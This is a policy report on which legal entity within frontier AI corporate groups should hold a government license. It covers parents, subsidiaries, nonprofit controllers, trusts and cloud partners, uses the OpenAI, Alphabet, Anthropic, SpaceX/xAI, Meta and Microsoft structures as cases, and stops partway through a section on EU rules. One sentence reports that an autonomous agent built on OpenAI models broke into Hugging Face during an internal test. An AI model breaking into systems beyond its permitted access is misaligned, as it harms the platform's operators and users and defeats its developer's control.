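# Which company should hold a frontier AI license: corporate groups, nonprofit parents and cloud partners

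## What a license binds and whom it must reach

A frontier AI license would be a government permission that a named legal person needs to train or release an AI model at the forefront of the technology. Legislators usually define such models by the amount of computation used in training, because a developer can calculate it before there is a finished model to test. California's SB 53, a transparency law of 2025, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above such a threshold is a frontier developer. The government would attach conditions to the license, such as security against theft, tests for dangerous capabilities and reports of accidents, and could withdraw it from a holder that broke them.

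Governments already license companies in aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. The license holder in those industries is usually easy to identify, such as an airline or a bank. Frontier AI is harder, because one company may train the model while a second owns that company, a nonprofit or a trust holds a veto, and a cloud provider owns the machines. Legislators who want to license frontier AI must decide which of these organizations will hold the license and which others its conditions must cover.

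### Where the idea came from

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capability and be able to revoke licenses. Later that year, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a framework for AI legislation that included licensing for advanced models. Altman and the senators were thinking mainly about whether to require licenses at all.

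The fullest early argument for licensing frontier AI was *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), by 24 authors at universities, think tanks and AI companies. They reasoned that fines punish a developer after the harm, while a license lets a regulator check beforehand. They proposed a license to deploy a model widely and perhaps another to develop it, since a model can leak or be used inside the company before any release. They wanted to limit licensing to the riskiest activities and warned that regulation can strengthen incumbents. They addressed who should hold the license only in a footnote, which says a government could license "either the activity or the entity."

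As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union requires frontier developers in general to hold a license. The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a very large model to notify the European Commission and manage the model's risks, but not to get permission. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, told agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. Just Security pointed out in June that a president could not impose it without an existing statute to rely on or a new one from Congress.

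The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is a license in all but name, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, uses the same label. This is hard for outsiders to judge, because the White House finalized the framework in August and had still not published it in mid-October. Without the text, they also cannot tell which company in a corporate group gives the undertakings. The government has also restricted a model without using any licensing law. The Brennan Center (2026) described a "chaotic" federal ban in June on foreigners using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

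Proposals in Congress differ along the distinction Anderljung and colleagues draw in their footnote, between licensing an activity and licensing an entity. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would license the activity by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal would license the entity. Her framework, which is not yet a bill, borrows from national bank charters. An AI company would need a federal charter to operate at all, with reapproval every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would do both by requiring authorization for companies to develop qualifying models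 and approval of the models before deployment, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. None of these is close to becoming law, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in Congress on which ideas could reach a final statute.

### Why a license names a legal person

A license for an activity still needs a holder, because its conditions are duties and only a legal person can owe a duty. A legal person is a human being, or an organization that the law treats as able to own property, sign contracts and answer in court. A model or a data center cannot pay a fine or appoint a safety officer. Governments register things as well as people, and *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) lists cars, pesticides and medical devices alongside doctors, lawyers and companies.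 But a person or organization has to register the car, and for medical devices the US regulator requires registration of both the device and the establishment that makes it.

A company is a legal person, but a group of companies generally is not, even though people often talk about it as one. A name like "Google" covers many companies, each with its own directors, accounts and debts, so a license has to be issued to one or more of them.

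A parent is a company that controls another, its subsidiary, usually by owning most of the voting shares. A group is a parent and all the companies it controls. Two companies are affiliates if one controls the other or if the same owner controls both. Control is the power to direct a company's decisions through votes, board appointments, contracts or dependence, though the legal threshold varies from law to law. A holding company exists mainly to own and control other companies, while an operating company employs the staff and does the work. A nonprofit may earn money but has no shareholders and may not pay out its surplus to private owners, though it can own a company that pays its investors. A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose.

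The choice of license holder matters because of limited liability. A shareholder can lose only what it paid for its shares, so a company's debts, including fines, stay with that company. The rule protects a parent company just as it protects an individual shareholder. Courts set it aside in narrow cases, chiefly where an owner has used the company as a sham. If legislators want a subsidiary's license to create duties or debts for the parent, they have to write that into the statute.

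### Seven functions that can sit in different companies

Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, divides the development of a frontier model into three stages that a government could license: setting up the hardware, training, and deployment. In his example, Microsoft would hold a license for its data centers, and OpenAI would apply for one license to train a model in them and another to offer it to customers. This scheme works well when each company makes its own decisions, but when companies own and finance one another, regulators also need to consider who decides to train a model, who holds the trained model, who pays, and who can stop the work.

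A single training run can cost more than $100 million in computing, so a board some levels above the engineers often decides how large the run will be, when it starts and what tests come first. The staff who do the training write the code, prepare the data and watch the run, using computers that their employer may own or rent.

Training produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy can run the model, even if they had no part in training it. This is why Smith wants security rules for data centers too. A foreign state could steal a model from a poorly defended cluster before its developer had released anything.

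Release means opening the model to outsiders, through an app, a paid interface or publication of the weights. A rule that begins at release leaves out everything earlier, as the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Yet the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The breach began during an internal test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. If one company in a corporate group trained the models and another released them, the accident would have happened at the first, while the legal duty would have fallen on the second.

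Payment matters because a financier can set deadlines and terms, and because a fine has no force against a company that can't pay it.

Stopping a model can mean halting a training run, cutting off customers, switching off machines or deleting copies. Each requires both technical access and legal authority, and a company may have one without the other. Once a developer has published the weights, nobody can recall them. Hadfield would require commercial customers to verify a model's registration before using it, potentially at every call, so that a government could quickly halt deployment by suspending the registration.

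### An invented group

Suppose Larch Holdings is the parent of two companies. Larch Research employs the engineers, and Larch Models owns the weights and sells access to them. A fourth company, Tarn Cloud, owns no Larch shares. It rents its data centers to Larch Research and has lent Larch Holdings most of the money that pays the rent. Tarn Cloud is a compute partner, a cloud or data-center company that supplies a developer's computing power and often finances it.

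| Function | Company |
|---|---|
| Deciding to train | Larch Holdings, whose board approves every large run |
| Doing the training | Larch Research |
| Holding the weights | Larch Models, on Tarn Cloud's servers |
| Owning the computers | Tarn Cloud |
| Releasing the model | Larch Models |
| Paying for it | Tarn Cloud, through its loans to Larch Holdings |
| Being able to stop it | Larch Research (a run), Larch Models (sales), Tarn Cloud (the machines), Larch Holdings (by instructing its subsidiaries) |

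The government licenses only Larch Research, because that company does the training. One condition of the license forbids a new training run until outside testers have examined the last model. The testers need until May, but the board of Larch Holdings wants to start in March. Larch Holdings appoints the directors of Larch Research and can replace any who object, so the run starts in March. The regulator can punish Larch Research for the breach, but the license does not mention Larch Holdings, where the board made the decision and where the papers that would explain it are kept.

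Next the regulator finds that the existing model is dangerous and withdraws the license. Larch Research stops training. Larch Models never needed a license, so it keeps selling the model, and Tarn Cloud's servers keep running it.

Fining Larch Research alone would work no better. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow penalties of $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. If Larch Research depends on a monthly fee from its parent and has $60 million in the bank, fines at that rate would empty its account in three days. Customers pay Larch Models, and limited liability prevents the regulator from collecting from that company or Larch Holdings unless the statute makes them liable.

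This can happen without the group planning it, because companies divide themselves up for tax or borrowing reasons, or to keep patents away from one subsidiary's creditors.

A license that binds one company can still discipline the others in its group. If Larch Research is the only Larch company allowed to train frontier models, and the government would refuse a license to any replacement, the board of Larch Holdings has good reason to obey conditions that do not legally bind it. That reason is weaker if the board can set up a second research company, move the engineers there and apply for a new license, or if the model already on sale earns enough for the group to manage without training another. The protection a single license gives therefore depends on how easily people, weights and contracts can move between companies.

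### Three answers

The simplest option is to license the company that trains the model, on the condition that it either performs the other functions itself or takes responsibility for them. A second option also covers the parent, with one lead authority overseeing the whole group, as the US Federal Reserve oversees the holding companies that own banks. This is called consolidated supervision. A third option is to forbid certain combinations. Jayapal's framework, for example, would let a company own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, though Broadband Breakfast notes that the framework neither defines "AI company" nor explains how the restrictions would apply to particular corporate structures.

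Supporters of these answers disagree on four points. The first is what counts as control. Tarn Cloud, for example, owns no part of Larch but could end its work by calling in the loans. The second is who should hold the power to stop a release, which becomes awkward when a nonprofit or a trust already has a veto. The third is whether groups can reorganize to get around a license, as Larch might with its second research company. The fourth is how much group supervision has achieved in finance, where regulators have tried it longest.

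## How frontier AI groups are put together

Most of Larch's features appear somewhere among the companies that train frontier models, though no real group divides its work as neatly. OpenAI has a nonprofit at the top. Google DeepMind is a unit that spans more than one company, and xAI now belongs to a rocket maker. Anthropic does nearly everything in one company and rents its computers from others, several of which own shares in it. Meta and Microsoft each develop models inside the publicly traded company itself.

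SpaceX, which owns xAI, and Anthropic each disclosed a great deal in 2026 by filing a prospectus on Form S-1, which a company must give the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it first sells shares to the public. OpenAI submitted a confidential draft in June, but Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that the company had not settled on a date.

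A prospectus shows investors who votes and who gets paid, but it is less useful for drafting a license because companies usually describe a whole group as one business. In SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), for example, "SpaceX" and "we" both mean the parent and its consolidated subsidiaries, so a statement that "we" trained a model does not identify which company in the group trained it.

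### OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit business in 2019 to raise money for computing. On October 28, 2025, it completed a recapitalization, changing who owned what kind of stake in the business. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion.

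Microsoft received a stake of about 27% in OpenAI, worth $135 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. That values the whole company at $500 billion. The Foundation held 26%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47% or so.

The OpenAI Foundation controls the company although Microsoft owns slightly more of it, because the Foundation's power does not depend on the size of its stake. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, who reviewed the plan alongside her Californian counterpart, said OpenAI had promised that the nonprofit would keep the right to appoint and remove the directors of the public benefit corporation. A committee of the nonprofit's board can also stop a release.

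The October 2025 percentages are out of date. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date* (2026). If all of that money bought new shares at that price, the new investors would own about 14% of the company. Earlier stakes would have shrunk by the same proportion, leaving Microsoft with about 23% and the Foundation with about 22%.

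The true figures may differ, because the recapitalization entitles the Foundation to more shares once the company's valuation reaches a certain level, and outsiders cannot see the current list of shareholders while the draft prospectus stays confidential. OpenAI has also reportedly discussed raising money at a valuation above $1.2 trillion, which would dilute existing shareholders again.

OpenAI's customer contracts in the United States name a subsidiary of OpenAI Group PBC, OpenAI OpCo, LLC, as the supplier of its services. ("OpCo" is short for operating company.) Taylor's announcement mentions only the Foundation and the PBC, so a regulator could not use it to work out which company employs the researchers or owns the weights. If a government licensed OpenAI OpCo and another subsidiary owned the weights, the government would have the same problem as with Larch Models. Licensing OpenAI Group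 PBC would put the duties one level higher, on the company whose board the Foundation appoints.

Microsoft's position rests on contracts as much as on shares. In 2019 it invested its first $1 billion and became the exclusive supplier of the computing power that OpenAI needed. In January 2025 the companies announced that OpenAI could build capacity elsewhere, mainly for research and training. They rewrote the agreement again that October, on these terms, which Fortune reported at the time:

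- Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's models through 2032, including any that reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work."
- Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030, or until an independent panel verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI, if that happens sooner.
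- Microsoft gives up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider, and OpenAI buys another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

Two separate corporate groups can offer the same model. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models to its own customers through Azure. If a government withdrew OpenAI's license, Microsoft would keep its contractual right to the models OpenAI had already trained. An order forbidding OpenAI to sell them would not bind Microsoft unless the statute covered everyone who supplies them.

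The computers OpenAI uses have a growing number of owners. OpenAI is working with Oracle and SoftBank on a very large data center in Abilene, Texas, and Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI had taken on $1.4 trillion in obligations over the next few years, including deals with the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. SmartAsset cites reports that OpenAI expects to spend nearly $280 billion more than it takes in between 2026 and 2030. Investors, lenders and suppliers will have to cover that gap, which gives them some influence over the size of the next training runs.

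### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is not a company, so a regulator could not issue a license to it. Google formed it in April 2023 by merging DeepMind, the London laboratory it bought in 2014, with Google Brain, a research team inside Google. DeepMind Technologies Limited, the British company that Google bought, still exists and files its own accounts. A regulator would have to license DeepMind Technologies Limited, Google LLC (which runs Google's business) or Alphabet Inc. (the listed parent of both).

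DeepMind Technologies, Alphabet's British subsidiary, would be a weak license holder on its own because nearly everything the regulator might want to stop happens in other companies. It earns most of its income by doing research for the rest of the group, and its 2019 accounts show that a related Google company forgave it £1.1 billion in loans and interest. Google sells the Gemini models, owns most of the data centers and designs many of the chips. Alphabet can pay for all of this from its profits, most of which come from advertising. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each.

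DeepMind's founders spent years trying to make the laboratory legally separate from Alphabet, its parent company. Parmy Olson reported this in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021, relying largely on people familiar with the talks. The founders believed that a single corporation should not control the powerful AI they hoped to build. One of their plans was to turn DeepMind into a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form that is common among charities and has members instead of shareholders. Alphabet would have kept funding the laboratory and received exclusive rights to its technology, on the condition that Alphabet did not use it for purposes such as weapons and surveillance.

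According to Olson, DeepMind's leaders described their plan to separate from Google at a staff retreat in Scotland in 2017. Two years later they registered new companies in Britain to prepare for it. Talks with Google gained momentum in 2020, when the two sides were discussing details such as whether they would keep sharing code. In April 2021 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told staff that the negotiations were over and that DeepMind would not get the autonomy it had asked for. A board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of its work.

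If the plan had succeeded, no shareholder would have owned DeepMind, while Alphabet would have paid for its models and had the exclusive right to use them. A license held by DeepMind would not have covered Alphabet, so the regulator would have needed another way to reach the company's financier and only customer. The plan failed, so Google was able to merge DeepMind with Brain two years later by an internal decision. For a Google license to cover the people who decide on training runs, it would have to name at least Google LLC, and probably Alphabet too.

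### Anthropic

Anthropic is the simplest of the newer companies in one respect, because its parent company, Anthropic, PBC, also develops and sells the Claude models. A license in that company's name would cover decision-making, training and release. Its ownership is harder to follow. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, describes "a novel capital and corporate governance structure" with five classes of shares.

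| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters | No |
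| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to keep the company faithful to its public benefit mission, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the trust is meant to have five trustees, and each founder who remains with the company has one vote on how Founder LLC uses its single share.

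At Anthropic, Founder LLC outvotes all the Class A holders on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), founders and employees acting together can also overrule the Trust. On paper, the most powerful holders, the Trust and Founder LLC, have no claim to profits through their special shares, but the founders also own ordinary Class A shares worth billions of dollars.

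Amazon and Google, by contrast, have large investments in Anthropic but no ordinary votes. Before the prospectus, the best evidence on Google's share came from court documents, which showed a stake of roughly 14% and a contractual limit of 15%, according to Fortune (2026). In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion more, $10 billion of it immediately and the rest if Anthropic met certain milestones.

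Anthropic filed fuller figures on November 17, projecting that Amazon would own 14.7% of its capital stock and Google 13.7% after its stock market listing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon also holds convertible notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares. It would own about 23.8% if it converted all of them, but Amazon chose not to waive a limit on its holding.

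Class N shares generally turn into voting Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. Amazon cannot gain votes by holding more Class N stock, but a buyer of its stake could get votes that Amazon never had. A license condition that required notice only when an existing investor's voting power changed would need to be broadened to cover such a sale.

Other Anthropic suppliers agreed to buy shares immediately after the listing. Google and Nvidia pledged $10 billion each, AMD $2.5 billion, Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft $1 billion each, and an affiliate of the chipmaker TSMC $500 million, for a total of $26 billion in nonvoting stock. Infobae's *Siete proveedores de Anthropic comprarán USD 26.000 millones de sus acciones* (2026) notes that some of these purchases fulfil older agreements. Google's purchase uses up an option in a financing contract from March 2026, and AMD's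 counts toward a $5 billion promise that accompanied a deal to sell servers to Anthropic.

In November, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure commitments to these suppliers and others came to $900.9 billion, about 35 times the $26 billion the suppliers are investing. About half, $451.6 billion, is due before the end of 2030. The $900.9 billion includes both purchases and leases. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts future leases in the October filing at $417 billion.

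Several companies own the machines Anthropic uses. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) lists contracts worth about $637 billion with seven suppliers: the cloud companies Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Lambda and Nscale, the chipmaker Broadcom, and SpaceX's AI business, SpaceXAI. Google could receive up to $114.5 billion through 2033. Spatacco, a stock writer for the Motley Fool, reports that Anthropic has separately pledged more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud business over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity.

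Some owners of the computing equipment are not cloud companies. In October a group of banks and investors announced a $63 billion structure that will buy processors and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic, according to Exame's *Google, Nvidia, Microsoft e outras gigantes da tecnologia investem US$ 26 bi* (2026). If a rule made "the cloud provider" responsible for security, it might be unclear which company that is, because the equipment could belong to a financing vehicle with no engineers while a different company runs the building.

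A regulator also cannot easily pick out one cluster as the place where Anthropic trains its models. The company told prospective investors that it treats chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD as a shared pool, and can move capacity between research, model development, customers and its own use of Claude, according to The Tribune's *Google, Nvidia, Microsoft among seven firms committing USD 26 billion to Anthropic* (2026). Machines that serve customers one week might therefore train a new model the next. The shared pool also makes Anthropic somewhat less dependent on any one supplier.

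Anthropic's partners also help release its models. Amazon offers Claude through Bedrock, its service for renting AI models. Spatacco puts the number of Claude customers there at more than 100,000. Microsoft offers Claude through Azure. Suspending Anthropic's license would stop these sales only if the suspension bound the resellers, or if Anthropic's contracts let it withdraw the model from them and it did so.

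Anthropic depends less on new funding than these commitments might suggest. Mowshowitz calculates from the prospectus that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Infobae reports that it had $33.2 billion in revenue and an operating loss of $1.3 billion from January to September 2026. A fine on Anthropic, PBC would therefore fall on a company that has the money from both customers and investors, unlike Larch Research, which receives a monthly fee.

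### xAI, X and SpaceX

xAI, which develops the Grok models, has gone through two mergers without leaving Elon Musk's control. On March 28, 2025, it acquired X Holdings, the owner of the social network X, formerly Twitter. X.AI Holdings Corp. then owned both the AI business and the social network. On February 2, 2026, SpaceX acquired X.AI Holdings in a deal that valued the rocket company at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). SpaceX accounted for both mergers as transactions between companies under common control.

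The merger agreement, SpaceX's *Exhibit 2.1*, shows that the legal form of a deal has little to do with the work the companies do. SpaceX set up two shell companies, K2 Merger Sub Inc. and K2 Merger Sub 2 LLC. K2 Merger Sub Inc. first merged into X.AI Holdings, which survived as a SpaceX subsidiary. The LLC was for a second merger. In such deals, the second merger usually folds the surviving corporation into the LLC, often for tax reasons, and the corporation ceases to exist. If a regulator had issued a license to that corporation, its staff could have kept doing the same work after the licensed company disappeared, under a parent the regulator had never examined.

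Musk clearly controls the group through his votes. Before it listed on June 12, 2026, SpaceX told investors that he would hold about 82.4% of the voting power after the listing, mostly through Class B shares with ten votes each, and that the Class B holders would elect a majority of the board. According to the cover of the prospectus, he will be able to control any matter that requires shareholders' approval. The group has no nonprofit or trust that could block his decision to train or release a model.

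SpaceX warned in its prospectus that its xAI subsidiary faces particular regulatory risk from the EU's AI Act and two state laws on frontier developers, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). SpaceX seems to expect regulators to look first at the subsidiary. But "xAI" has at different times meant the original start-up, the holding company that also owned X, and a part of SpaceX, so a license would have to give the exact registered name.

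xAI also depends on its parent, SpaceX, for money. SpaceX spent $10.1 billion on capital projects in the first quarter of 2026, $7.72 billion of it on AI, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing* (2026). The AI segment lost $2.5 billion that quarter and $6.4 billion in 2025. A regulator that fined xAI would in practice be relying on SpaceX to pay, but limited liability would protect SpaceX from having to, as it protects Larch Holdings.

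A licensed company can lose key people as well as money. In June 2026 SOC Investment Group, a shareholder organization, complained to the SEC that SpaceX's prospectus did not mention an exodus of xAI's co-founders after the merger, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). The complaint concerned investors, but a licensing authority that had approved xAI partly because of who ran its research would also have reason to ask for prompt notice of such departures.

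SpaceX also owns computers that a rival depends on. It has two very large data centers, Colossus and Colossus II, in Memphis and in Mississippi, according to *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026). Anthropic rents capacity at Colossus for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. Your AI Reference (2026) takes these terms from CNBC's reporting on SpaceX's prospectus.

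SpaceX, the parent of one frontier developer, can take computers away from another, Anthropic, with three months' notice. Anthropic's other contracts would reduce the harm, but its dependence on SpaceX is growing. Kahawatungu reports that Anthropic expects to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceXAI and Nvidia. If a license required SpaceX to cut off an unlicensed customer that competes with it, SpaceX might comply willingly but judge doubtful cases poorly.

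### Meta and Microsoft

Meta develops its models inside Meta Platforms, Inc., the listed parent. Its main AI unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, is a division created in 2025. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, has about 61% of the votes through special shares, so he controls both the parent and the laboratory. Meta's Llama license agreements name Meta Platforms, Inc. as the supplier in most countries and an Irish subsidiary in the European Union.

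A government license for the parent would cover nearly everything, with two gaps. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, so it cannot recall them. Meta also does not own every machine it uses. In 2025 it formed a joint venture for Hyperion, a data center project in Louisiana. Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital took 80% of the venture, while Meta kept 20% and leases the buildings.

Microsoft also develops models inside the listed parent, through Microsoft AI, a division it set up in 2024. No shareholder controls Microsoft, and it owns a global cloud business, so it could train, sell and switch off its own model without asking a partner. Microsoft is difficult for a licensing law to handle because it plays so many roles in other groups. It is a large shareholder in OpenAI and resells its models. It has also agreed to buy $1 billion of Anthropic stock, supplies computing to Anthropic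 and sells Claude to its own customers. A license for Microsoft's own models would not cover these activities unless legislators also wrote duties for investors, cloud providers and resellers.

### Where the functions sit

A regulator could fill in most of the following table from public sources. "Not public" marks points on which the companies' main announcements and filings do not clearly name a legal entity or decision-making body. These gaps are mostly between a parent and its subsidiaries, where companies have little reason to explain the division of work to investors. A license application could require companies to provide the missing information.

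| Function | OpenAI | Alphabet | Anthropic | SpaceX (xAI) | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to train | OpenAI Group PBC; approving body not public | Google or Alphabet; approving body not public | Anthropic, PBC | Musk controls the parent; formal approving body not public | Meta Platforms, Inc. | Microsoft Corporation |
| Doing the training | A company in OpenAI Group; which one is not public | Google LLC and DeepMind Technologies Limited; division of work not public | Anthropic, PBC | xAI subsidiary; exact company not public | Meta Platforms, Inc. | Microsoft Corporation |
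| Holding the weights | Owner within the group not public; Microsoft has access through 2032 | Owner within the group not public | Anthropic, PBC, with copies on partners' machines | Not public | Meta Platforms, Inc., and anyone who downloaded Llama | Microsoft Corporation, for its own models |
| Owning the computers | Microsoft, Oracle and others | Mostly Google | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, leasing vehicles and others | SpaceX group; exact company not public | Meta and joint ventures | Mostly Microsoft |
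| Releasing the model | OpenAI OpCo, LLC; Microsoft through Azure | Google LLC and regional subsidiaries | Anthropic, PBC; Amazon and Microsoft as resellers | xAI subsidiary; exact company not public | Meta Platforms, Inc., and an Irish subsidiary | Microsoft Corporation and regional subsidiaries |
| Paying for it | Investors, lenders and customers | Alphabet | Investors, lenders and customers | SpaceX | Meta, with outside finance for some data centers | Microsoft |
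| Being able to stop it | OpenAI Group PBC; the Foundation (releases); cloud partners (machines) | Google and Alphabet | Anthropic, PBC; resellers (their own sales); suppliers (machines) | SpaceX, under Musk's control | Meta, except for published weights | Microsoft |

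## Licensing the company that trains the model

American lawmakers have mostly used training, one of the seven functions that a group can divide among its companies, to decide which company must comply. California, New York and Illinois each regulate the company that trains a frontier model, and the best-known House bill would do the same. None of the three state laws requires a license, but a licensing statute would also need to define which companies it covers, and its drafters would probably start from these laws' definitions.

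### The case for the trainer

The main argument for licensing the trainer is that its staff know the model best. They chose the data, ran or skipped the tests, and were watching when a run went wrong. A regulator may need to hear from them within hours. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone may soon die or suffer serious injury, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Engineers at Larch Research would notice such an incident themselves, while the board of Larch Holdings would have to wait for their report.

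Outside evaluators would also need to work at the company that trains the model, because a holding company may have only a board, a few lawyers and a bank account, which would leave them little to examine. On November 30, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline for federal legislation that included independent evaluators with "employee-like access," according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

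A company can also determine for itself whether it trains a frontier model. Lawyers can take months to settle whether one company controls another, as Tarn Cloud's loans to Larch suggest. To find out whether it has passed 10^26 operations, a company needs only the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, reaches that total in about 12 days. At Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, the training test identifies a single company in each case. OpenAI and SpaceX do not say publicly which subsidiary trains their models, but they can check their own employment and cloud contracts.

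Airline regulation offers some support for this approach. The US Federal Aviation Administration issues an operating certificate to American Airlines, Inc., which flies the planes, not to its listed parent, American Airlines Group Inc. The certificate holder is responsible for flying safely and must itself employ qualified managers, including a director of safety. A separate law covers the owners, limiting foreigners to a quarter of an airline's voting shares.

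The airline rules also offer supporters an answer to some of the problems with licensing only Larch Research. A statute could refuse a license to any company that lacks the means to comply. The applicant would have to own the weights or have a contractual right to recall them, have the authority to stop a training run without its parent's consent, and have enough money or insurance to pay a large fine. Larch Research would fail all of these tests today, so Larch Holdings would have to reorganize the group before it could train anything. The parent would still owe no duty to the regulator. The hardest problem for this approach is that the parent could still replace any director of Larch Research who stopped a run.

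### What "trained" means in state law

California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model," according to the text on CounselStack, a legal database. The person must also have used, or intend to use, enough computing power on that model to pass the law's threshold. Computing power used for later fine-tuning and other material changes counts toward the threshold.

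The definition refers to a "person," so the state has to assess each company separately. Larch Research is a frontier developer because it trained the model, but Larch Models is not, because it only stores and sells it. Larch Holdings probably isn't one either, although a state lawyer could argue that its board "initiated" the training by approving the run. The more natural reading is that legislators chose that word to cover runs that have started but not finished. Larch Holdings could also reply that it used no computing power itself.

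Because of the words "has trained", the duties stay with the company that trained the model, even if the model later changes hands. If Larch Research sold all its rights in the model to an outsider, the buyer would have the weights without becoming a frontier developer. Under the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, a buyer of the full intellectual property rights would take over the seller's duties. California's definitions contain no such rule.

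The computing test has a similar gap. Suppose Larch Research trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations. A new sister company, Larch Tuning, then uses another 6 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, a stage in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards the better attempts. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, so this is a frontier model. But neither company has used more than 10^26 operations, so on a literal reading the model has no frontier developer. A court might avoid that result by finding that the two companies trained the model together. Legislators could remove the doubt by counting affiliates' computing power together.

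SB 53 also does not settle whether a sister company is a "third party." A frontier developer must publish a report on a new model when it deploys the model, meaning when it makes the model available to a third party. If Larch Models is a third party, Larch Research deploys the model by handing it over and must publish the report. If Larch Models is not, Larch Research never deploys the model, and Larch Models, which sells it to the public, owes no report because it is not a frontier developer.

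Under SB 53, a frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law defines affiliates by control, whether direct or through intermediaries, but does not define "control". Only large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and only they face the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A parent's revenue can therefore bring its laboratory under the stricter rules without creating any duty for the parent.

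New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and largely follows California's definitions. So does Illinois's SB 315, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts among the three state laws on frontier AI. The New York and Illinois laws also require large frontier developers to keep current filings on their ownership with state agencies, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. New York would therefore know that Larch Holdings owns Larch Research, but only Larch Research would have a duty to file, and the state would gain no power over its parent.

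### Europe's "provider"

The EU's AI Act can apply to a different company, because its duties for general-purpose models fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. The heaviest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk," which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

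The European Commission explained in guidelines of July 2025 how it would apply the definition when more than one organization has a hand in a model:

- If one company commissions a model from another and puts it on the market, the company that commissioned it is the provider.
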